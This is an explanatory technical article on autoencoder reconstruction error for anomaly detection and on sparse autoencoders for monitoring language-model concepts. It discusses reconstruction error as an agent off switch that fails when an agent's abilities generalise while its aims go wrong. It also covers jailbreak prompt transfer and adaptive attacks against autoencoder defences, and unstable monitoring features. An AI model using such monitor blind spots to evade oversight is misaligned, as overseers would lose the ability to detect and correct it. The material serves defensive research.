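An auto-encoder's reconstruction error is guaranteed to be large only when the input is far from everything the decoder can output. Training brings the decoder's outputs close to the training data, but the objective doesn't prevent the decoder from also producing outputs far from that data. Reconstruction error therefore measures how far an input is from what the network can reconstruct, which may include much more than the training data.

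Regularisation can help an auto-encoder detect such inputs. The denoiser from the earlier example multiplies the first coordinate by 0.909, so it misses (100, 0) by about 9, a squared error of about 83. But this depends on the data having a single centre. The denoiser trained on Alain and Bengio's spiral made almost no correction halfway between two arms, so its reconstruction error there was also almost zero.

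### Searching for blind spots

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that for any distance, a fully trained linear auto-encoder perfectly reconstructs some point at least that far from every training example. They construct this point by projecting the data onto the directions that the code keeps, then moving outwards along those directions from the edge of the projected data.

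Far enough from the data, an auto-encoder with rectified linear units acts like a linear network, because moving further out switches no more units on or off. Bouman and Heskes trained small auto-encoders on artificial two-dimensional data and mapped the reconstruction error over the plane. With rectified linear units and a single Gaussian cluster, they found a region well outside the data where the error was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. Sigmoid units did not produce such a region, but with two clusters the error was low in a band between the clusters.

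They then trained a convolutional auto-encoder with a two-number code on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched the codes and found one that decoded to a shape with features of these digits but no clear resemblance to any of them. The shape's reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. A second network, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 on its training images.

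These images are the decoder's own outputs, so it isn't very surprising that the network could reconstruct them. They prove that blind spots exist, which an attacker could use, but not that ordinary anomalies often fall there. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, rebuilt the first auto-encoder and tested it on real images of the other seven digits. Its AUC was 0.866, which means that a randomly chosen unfamiliar digit had a higher error than a randomly chosen familiar one about 87% of the time (0.5 would be chance).

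The blind spots are also unpredictable. Bouman and Heskes found that they depended on the random starting weights and on which digits counted as normal, and that some vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. A designer without examples of anomalies can't tell whether a particular network has blind spots. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching each trained network for such inputs, using gradient descent when the code is too large to search on a grid, though failing to find any doesn't rule them out.

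Some generalisation is also welcome. In the network trained on 0s and 1s, one region with low error but few training examples contained 1s written at an unusual slant, which a user would probably not want the alarm to flag.

### Unfamiliar inputs that are easier than the training data

An alternative is to estimate the probability density of the training data and flag inputs where it is low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Glow, a generative model that can compute the density exactly. The table gives Glow's average score in bits per dimension, where a lower score means a higher density. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs.

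| Training data | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures, gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than new CIFAR-10 pictures. The gap was 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in each image. The whole distribution of scores was shifted, so a few odd images didn't cause the gap. Variational auto-encoders and PixelCNN, which generates images pixel by pixel, failed in the same way. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher density than new house numbers.

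A Gaussian model reproduces this asymmetry. Fit it to $d$ independent values with mean 0 and variance 1, then give it data with the same mean and variance $v$. The average negative log density is

$$\frac{d}{2}\big(\log 2\pi + v\big),$$

which falls as $v$ falls. Data with variance 0.25 therefore score better than the training data, because they crowd around the centre, where the density is highest. If the model is fitted to variance 0.25 instead, data with variance 1 score much worse. Nalisnick and colleagues give a similar explanation for a simplified version of Glow, in terms of the means and variances of the two data sets and the curvature of the model.

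Reconstruction error can be lower on inputs outside the training data than on inputs like those in it. Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational auto-encoder on sharp, high-quality photographs and then gave it blurred ones. It reconstructed the most strongly blurred images with about one-ninth the squared error of the sharp images, because blur removes the fine detail that it reproduced badly. A detector that flags large errors would therefore flag the sharp photographs before the most blurred ones.

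*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) describes another case from particle physics. The physicists trained an auto-encoder on simulated jets (sprays of particles) from top quarks and tried to detect hypothetical jets that partly consist of dark matter. The AUC rose early in training, then fell to about 0.5 as the network got better at rebuilding ordinary jets. Narrowing the code from six numbers to as few as two made no difference. Detection worked when they trained on the dark-matter jets and tried to detect the top-quark jets instead. They call this complexity bias, because such auto-encoders tend to detect only anomalies that are more complex than the training data.

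One simple response is to also flag unusually small errors, as *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026) does for maps of the universe's matter. This should catch the heavily blurred photographs, but not the dark-matter jets, whose errors look ordinary.

### Rebuilding the input from a classifier's features

Detection works better when the detector uses features from a classifier. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021), which detects adversarial perturbations, uses the classifier's own layers as the encoder. MagNet's detector uses separate auto-encoders, so a perturbation aimed at the classifier may barely affect them.

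1. Attach a decoder to the classifier's feature layers. Train both together on clean images, to give the right label and to rebuild the image.
2. Subtract the reconstruction from the input.
3. Pass the difference to a second auto-encoder, trained on the differences for clean images. Its reconstruction error is the anomaly score.
4. Reject the image if the score is more than about three standard deviations above the clean average for MNIST, or two for CIFAR-10.

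A perturbation that changes the label must also change the features, and the decoder then reconstructs a visibly different image. On MNIST, single-step adversarial perturbations moved the features by 102.6 on average, compared with 63.3 for Gaussian noise of similar strength. The second auto-encoder helps because adversarial images differ from clean ones in the pattern of their reconstruction errors as well as the size.

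The detector DAFAR caught every adversarial image produced by single-step attacks on MNIST, with false alarms on 0.16% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it caught every such image for most attack strengths, with 3.49% false alarms, but missed some with the faintest perturbations. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the images that pass the detector, since filters work best on faint perturbations.

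The standard attacks used to test DAFAR only had to fool the classifier. An adaptive attacker would look for a perturbation that changes the label while keeping the anomaly score low, and DAFAR's results give little evidence of how hard that is. Its argument also doesn't directly apply to distribution shift, because an unfamiliar image doesn't have to disturb the features in any particular way.

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, apply an auto-encoder to unfamiliar medical images. They take features from a frozen, pretrained vision transformer and train a small auto-encoder to rebuild those features. Instead of adding up the squared errors equally, they weight the difference $r$ between the features and their reconstruction by its usual variation on familiar data:

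$$S(x) = r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of $r$ on familiar images. A small error in a direction that the auto-encoder normally rebuilds very accurately then counts for more than a large error in a direction that always varies.

Averaged over five tests, this raised the AUC from 81.56% to 86.01%, slightly above the 85.34% of the best competing method, which needs class labels. For skin lesions of an unfamiliar type, the AUC was 59.24%. The average false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate was 42.72%. If an alarm counts as a positive, a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images also flags about 43% of the familiar ones. At those rates, if 1 scan in 100 were unfamiliar, about 1 alarm in 45 would be correct.

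The weighting also can't fix the linear counterexample. At (100, 0) the difference $r$ is zero, so the score is zero whatever the weights.

### Raising the error away from the data

A more direct repair is to change the training so that the network can't rebuild so much. The CMS Collaboration does this by treating low error as high probability:

$$p(x) \propto e^{-e(x)}.$$

During training, a sampler starts from many points and moves each one in small steps towards lower error, with some added noise:

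$$x \leftarrow x - \lambda \nabla e(x) + \sigma \epsilon.$$

The points collect wherever the network reconstructs inputs well. Training then minimises the Wasserstein distance between these points and the real data, which is the average distance the points would have to move to match the data. If points gather far from the data, as they would along the first axis in the linear example, this distance is large and training raises the reconstruction error there.

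With this method, the network detected a wide range of the hypothetical jets, even when the code was wider than the input. The method also worked when the two kinds of jet were swapped. But each jet had only eight features, and estimating the distance becomes much harder in high dimensions, so the result may not extend to photographs. The sampler can also miss regions of low error.

Yamaç and colleagues use perturbed copies of the training data instead. For a clean input $s$ and a perturbed copy $\tilde{s}$, with reconstruction $\hat{s}$ of the copy, they add the terms

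$$d(\hat{s}, s) + \max\big(0,\; \alpha\, d(\tilde{s}, s) - d(\hat{s}, \tilde{s})\big)$$

to the ordinary reconstruction error, where $d$ is a measure of distance. The first term is the denoising objective. The second requires the reconstruction to stay far enough from the perturbed input, with a larger gap for larger perturbations. They call this "push and pull". They can also train a second auto-encoder in the same way on the codes of the first. In the test with 4s, 5s and 7s, the first auto-encoder rebuilt 1s well, and the second one exposed them.

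The table gives the AUC for detecting degraded photographs.

| Degradation | Ordinary auto-encoder | Variational | Push and pull | With a second auto-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.568 | 0.133 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Rain | 0.440 | 0.791 | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| Underwater | 0.295 | 0.449 | 0.967 | 0.985 |

The training perturbations were artificial blur, sensor noise, resampling and JPEG compression, but not rain or underwater images, so the repair generalized beyond them. The gain was smaller when the unfamiliar images differed in content. With one CIFAR-10 class treated as normal and the other nine as anomalies, the average AUC was 71.73%, against 69.6% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

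### Which repairs need examples of the anomaly

None of these four methods trains on real anomalies. DAFAR and MaRS use only normal data, and the CMS method generates its own points to push away from. For push and pull, the designer must pick the perturbations, and Yamaç and colleagues' guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that those perturbations sample. The coverage argument therefore applies to anomaly detection as well, although the results for rain suggest that the perturbations need not match the anomaly closely.

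Methods that train a detector on synthetic anomalies depend more on the designer's guess about what real anomalies look like. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) calls it a severe drawback that the synthetic anomalies must match the real ones, whose distribution is unknown.

Model selection can also use examples of anomalies. In the CIFAR-10 test, Yamaç and colleagues followed an earlier protocol that picks the best version of each network on a validation set containing anomalies. A user without any anomalies couldn't do this, and might get worse results. The CMS Collaboration avoided the problem by stopping training at the lowest Wasserstein distance, which needs only normal data and coincided with the best detection.

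### An alarm as an off switch

In AI safety discussions, people have proposed using reconstruction error to shut down an AI agent when it encounters situations unlike its training data. Suppose a factory robot chases a dropped part and opens the emergency exit. An auto-encoder trained on factory scenes can't compress the daylight and open sky, so the reconstruction error rises sharply and a simpler controller stops the robot.

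The main objection is that the alarm may fail in the situations that matter most. Suppose the factory instead installs a new machine with its own AI system. It looks much like the other machines, so the auto-encoder reconstructs the scene well, but the robot has never trained alongside another AI and may behave badly. A low error shows that the network can compress the scene, not that training prepared the robot to act in it.

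The forum question *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* quotes AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's argument that an actively harmful failure requires intelligence, and that a trained model can be intelligent only in ways it has exercised during training. The dangerous case is therefore an agent whose abilities still work in a new situation while its aims go wrong. If the auto-encoder can also compress inputs from the new situation well, its reconstruction error stays low and doesn't flag the situation when the agent is most capable of doing harm.

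This assumes that the auto-encoder and the agent generalise to the same situations. A small auto-encoder trained only on factory scenes might generalise much less than the agent and so give more warnings, including many about harmless changes. In another version of the proposal, the robot predicts its next sensor readings and is shut down when the prediction errors add up. This could catch a new machine that looks ordinary but moves in unexpected ways. It would still miss a situation that the robot predicts accurately but handles badly.

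## Whether sparse auto-encoders on language models are stable under changed inputs

Unlike the auto-encoders in the earlier examples, sparse auto-encoders on language models take as input the activations that one layer of the model computes while processing a text. Researchers try to name each entry of the code, called a feature, with a label such as "mentions of living rooms", so that people can monitor which concepts the model is using. This purpose requires more stability than classifying digits does. A digit classifier can still give the right answer when part of its code changes, but if a named feature switches off while its concept is still in the text, anyone relying on that feature gets a wrong reading.

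### From activations to named features

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector $h$ for every token. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, $h$ has 3,584 entries. The sparse auto-encoder computes a code $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

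The code is much wider than the input, with 16,000 or 131,000 entries in the auto-encoders most often used with this model, so only sparsity prevents the auto-encoder from simply copying its input. *Position* (2025), which favours using sparse auto-encoders to discover unknown concepts, justifies sparsity on the grounds that a collection of texts may involve a great many concepts but a single sentence involves few.

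The function $\phi$ sets most entries of the code to 0. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares five ways of doing this, three of which are relevant here.

- ReLU with an $\ell_1$ penalty replaces negative scores with 0, and training penalises the sum of the remaining entries.
- TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to 0.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets any score below it to 0.

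With TopK and JumpReLU, a small change in the input can change the code abruptly. Suppose $k = 2$ and the three highest scores are 5.00, 1.02 and 1.00. If a change in wording raises the last score by 0.03, that feature enters the code at 1.03 and the feature at 1.02 drops to 0. Half of the active features have changed, although $h$ has hardly moved. The feature at 5.00 is far enough above the cutoff to stay active. Rifai and colleagues expected sparse auto-encoders with sigmoid units to be insensitive to small changes, but their argument doesn't cover features close to a TopK or JumpReLU cutoff.

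### Replacing one word

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an auto-encoder's code changes when the text changes slightly. The study used two Gemma 2 models with JumpReLU auto-encoders and Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with a TopK auto-encoder. Its four data sets contained harmful and harmless requests, news headlines, film reviews, and sentences about art or science. Most texts were under 30 tokens.

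Their main measure is the concept overlap ratio. If $\mathcal{I}_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active features in a code, the overlap between the codes of two texts is

$$\frac{|\mathcal{I}_k(z)\cap\mathcal{I}_k(z')|}{k}.$$

In the mildest test, another language model produced 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original ranged from 66.2% (Llama 3 8B) to 73.4% (Gemma-2-2B with 16,000 features). On the same model, wider auto-encoders had slightly lower overlap. On Gemma-2-9B, it was 71.5% with 16,000 features and 68.7% with 131,000.

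Li and colleagues also tested whether a synonym could switch individual features on or off, and it never did. However, they chose the features with the highest activation for the switching-off test and those with the lowest for the switching-on test, which makes the result weaker evidence of stability. Some of the features with the lowest activation are probably dead, meaning that no text activates them. The two results are consistent if the strongest features are stable and most of the turnover happens among weakly active ones.

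Some of the drop of about 30% should be expected, because one word is a good part of the content of a headline of five to ten tokens, and synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. Li and colleagues also found that deliberately chosen changes to a single token could replace most of the active features and switch off even strong ones.

To find out whether the language model or the auto-encoder was responsible for the changed features, they trained linear classifiers on $h$ to detect a text's topic or tone, such as whether it was about business. When they ran the classifiers on the adversarially changed texts, the share of texts in which a classifier missed the topic rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The topic was therefore still easy to find in the model's activations, even though the auto-encoder's features had changed a great deal.

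This control is useful, but it compares a trained classifier with a simple count of features. A classifier trained on the sparse code might also have identified the topic from the features that stayed active. The result is a problem mainly for someone who reads the list of active features directly.

### Features close to the cutoff

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested the cutoff explanation with TopK auto-encoders on GPT-2, a small and much older language model. For each feature $i$ they measured sensitivity, the probability that a feature active on a text $x$ is also active on a paraphrase $x'$:

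$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\;\mathbb{P}_{x'}\big[A_i(x')=1\big],$$

where $A_i(x)=1$ means that the feature is active. Common features, which are active at least half of the time, almost always stayed active. Rare features, active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, did not, and they became less stable as $k$ increased. The table gives averages over three widths. A close call is a case where the scores just above and just below the cutoff differ by less than 0.01.

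| Features kept ($k$) | Sensitivity of rare features | Close calls |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width made almost no difference when $k$ stayed the same. $k$ probably affects stability because scores lie closer together further down the ranking, so a small shift is enough to reorder them. Consistent with this, active features nearest the cutoff dropped out of the paraphrase's code 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. Over the same range of $k$, reconstruction error in the widest auto-encoder fell from 1.35 to 0.89, so a designer who looked only at reconstruction would pick the least stable features.

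Some of this instability may be correct behaviour. A rare feature might represent a particular phrase, in which case it should switch off when a paraphrase removes that phrase. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat sensitivity as a test of reliability, not of meaning.

They also tried to fix this by adding a term to the training objective so that features active on a text still rank above their closest competitors on its paraphrases. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, with nearly the same reconstruction error. The fix requires paraphrases, so someone still has to decide which changes preserve the meaning.

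Features that researchers select for a purpose can be more dependable. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) searched for features linked to five personality traits, then repeated the search after a language model had paraphrased all 500 pairs of texts for each trait. The selected features still passed the original thresholds. The conscientiousness feature was active on 349 paraphrased texts that expressed the trait and 20 that did not. The counts for openness were much closer, at 208 and 113. A feature can also pass a threshold on average without staying active on every paraphrase.

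### An auto-encoder inside the model

In the studies described so far, the auto-encoder did not affect the language model's computation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) inserts one into the language model, so that all later layers receive $\hat{h}$ instead of $h$. This is purification in a hidden layer, as in Lamb and colleagues' fortified networks, but it uses auto-encoders that other researchers had already trained for interpretation and leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

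Adversarial prompts made to get harmful output from one model often work on another, and auto-encoders reduced this transfer in tests on six Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral models. When both models contained an auto-encoder, the median success rate on the second model fell from 8.75% to 2.65% for one attack and from 15.25% to 5.35% for another. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for the first attack.

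Sparser codes gave more protection. The table shows results for prompts that were made for the ordinary Gemma-2-9B and then used on the same model with an auto-encoder at layer 20. On the ordinary model, 77.3% of the prompts succeeded.

| Average number of active features | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

The auto-encoder's layer mattered at least as much. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the success rate was 0.9% at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, it was 0.0% at layer 7 and 59.6% at layer 23, about the same as the 58.8% without an auto-encoder. The success rate also seems to depend on which auto-encoder is used. With two different ones at layer 19 of LLaMA 8B, it was 22.5% and 0.5%.

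These results don't contradict Li and colleagues, because the defence can work even when the code is unstable. An adversarial prompt depends on fairly exact activations, and a rough reconstruction may disturb them enough to make the prompt fail, even if the auto-encoder used the wrong features.

The effect is less clear when the attacker knows about the auto-encoder. For the first attack, the average success rate over the six models was 59.4% without an auto-encoder. With one, it was 17.5% for prompts made for the ordinary model and 23.2% for prompts made for the protected model. On Gemma-2-9B, the success rate rose from 9.2% to 38.1% when the attacker knew about the auto-encoder.

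Saiyed and colleagues argue that the protection doesn't come from hidden gradients, since the attacker could compute gradients through the auto-encoder. But on the protected LLaMA 8B, 26.1% of harmful requests succeeded with no attack, and only 14.2% with the attack made for that system. The attack was evidently not finding the best prompts, so a stronger one might succeed considerably more often, as happened with purifiers for images. The second attack doesn't use gradients and also became less successful, which is some evidence for their view.

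The biggest gap in the evidence is how the auto-encoders affect normal performance. Saiyed and colleagues measure normal behaviour by how the models respond to harmful requests without an attack. On these requests, the auto-encoders lowered the average rate of harmful output from 30.9% to 16.0%, but in LLaMA 8B they raised it from 18.8% to 26.1%. The researchers recommend middle layers because very early and very late ones had worse side effects. These results don't show whether the model can still write a correct program or answer a question about history. A model that produced nonsense would also produce little harmful output, and a code with 11 active features probably discards a lot of information.

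### Sparse features as inputs to a classifier

Information that the auto-encoder discards may not matter on familiar text but may be needed on other text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse features as inputs to a classifier, the traditional role of auto-encoder features. The tests covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from a front page, and mainly used Gemma-2-9B.

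1. Run the language model on each training text and encode its activations at the last token.
2. For each feature, calculate the difference between its average value on "yes" texts and on "no" texts.
3. Keep the features with the largest differences, typically 16 or 128 of them.
4. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on those features.

The researchers hoped that a classifier with a few meaningful inputs would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. For comparison, they trained ordinary classifiers directly on $h$. Adding sparse features to the available methods did not consistently improve results with plentiful data, scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

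The data-shift tests used eight tasks. Three were translated into another language, three had names changed or cartoon characters substituted, and two were replaced with harder published versions. Logistic regression on $h$ was generally more robust to these shifts than the sparse features were.

In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French. Kantamneni and colleagues then had the phrase translated into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate only for English.

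The researchers also tested whether the classifiers had relied on irrelevant features. They had another language model rank eight features by relevance, then removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 for two of three tasks, far less than the shift had lowered it. So most of the problem lay in the features themselves. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than those in the researchers' earlier post.

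The French example looks like a failure of coverage, but the experiment can't confirm this because it didn't vary the auto-encoder's training text. The auto-encoder might equally have a separate feature for the French phrase, and the English training examples gave no reason to select it.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) varied the training text. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model, then tested them on data sets and disguises that were not used in training. A linear classifier on $h$ still had an AUC of about 0.999 on these unfamiliar requests. A classifier with about 20 sparse features fitted the familiar data well but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests.

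The original auto-encoders were trained on general text, so they might have lacked features specific to conversations. Training them further on chat data closed about half of the gap, which is direct evidence that the training data's coverage matters but doesn't explain the whole gap. Adding the classifier's own training prompts to the chat data made no significant difference.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the full reconstruction $\hat{h}$. It scored lower than a classifier trained on $h$, by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. After the extra training on chat data, the gap on unfamiliar data was still 0.039. The auto-encoder had discarded information that was almost redundant on familiar requests but useful on new ones. This larger gap would be hard to predict from the auto-encoder's reconstruction error on familiar text.

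Smith and colleagues point out that the comparison is slightly unfair to sparse features. They had used these features to discover that only the harmless requests contained questions, and they removed such clues before training any of the classifiers. Without that step, the linear classifier might have relied on question marks and done worse on new data. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose similar flaws.

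Auto-encoder features sometimes transfer to new data better than linear classifiers do. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. On the familiar data set, the best single features were about 80% accurate, and linear classifiers about 90%. On other data sets, a few features matched the linear classifier on a second set of reading questions, and some beat it on questions about celebrities, but the features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions.

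For several of the other data sets, Heindrich and colleagues also found good features that the search on the original data had missed. Combining more features improved accuracy on familiar data but did not beat the best single feature on the other data sets. At least some of the failure therefore comes from using familiar examples to choose features, and a better dictionary of features wouldn't fix that.

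### How far the training text determines the features

The features that a sparse auto-encoder learns depend on its random starting weights as well as its training data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the starting weights. Auto-encoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features between runs. TopK auto-encoders varied more than those with ReLU and an $\ell_1$ penalty, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the concepts that the model uses.

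The training text still influences which features are learned, as the chat experiment showed, but the same text can produce many different sets of features. *FaithfulSAE* (2025), which aims to remove dependence on outside data sets, suggests that the sparsity penalty may contribute to this variation by suppressing features at random.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auto-encoders can reconstruct activations well with much less training data than researchers usually use, but that learning features that recur from one run to the next takes more data.

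A feature that recurs between runs may still disappear when someone rewords the text. In Huang and colleagues' narrowest auto-encoders, increasing the training data from 200,000 to 10 million tokens lowered the sensitivity of rare features to paraphrase from 0.802 to 0.650. Part of that drop may have occurred because longer training changed which features counted as rare.
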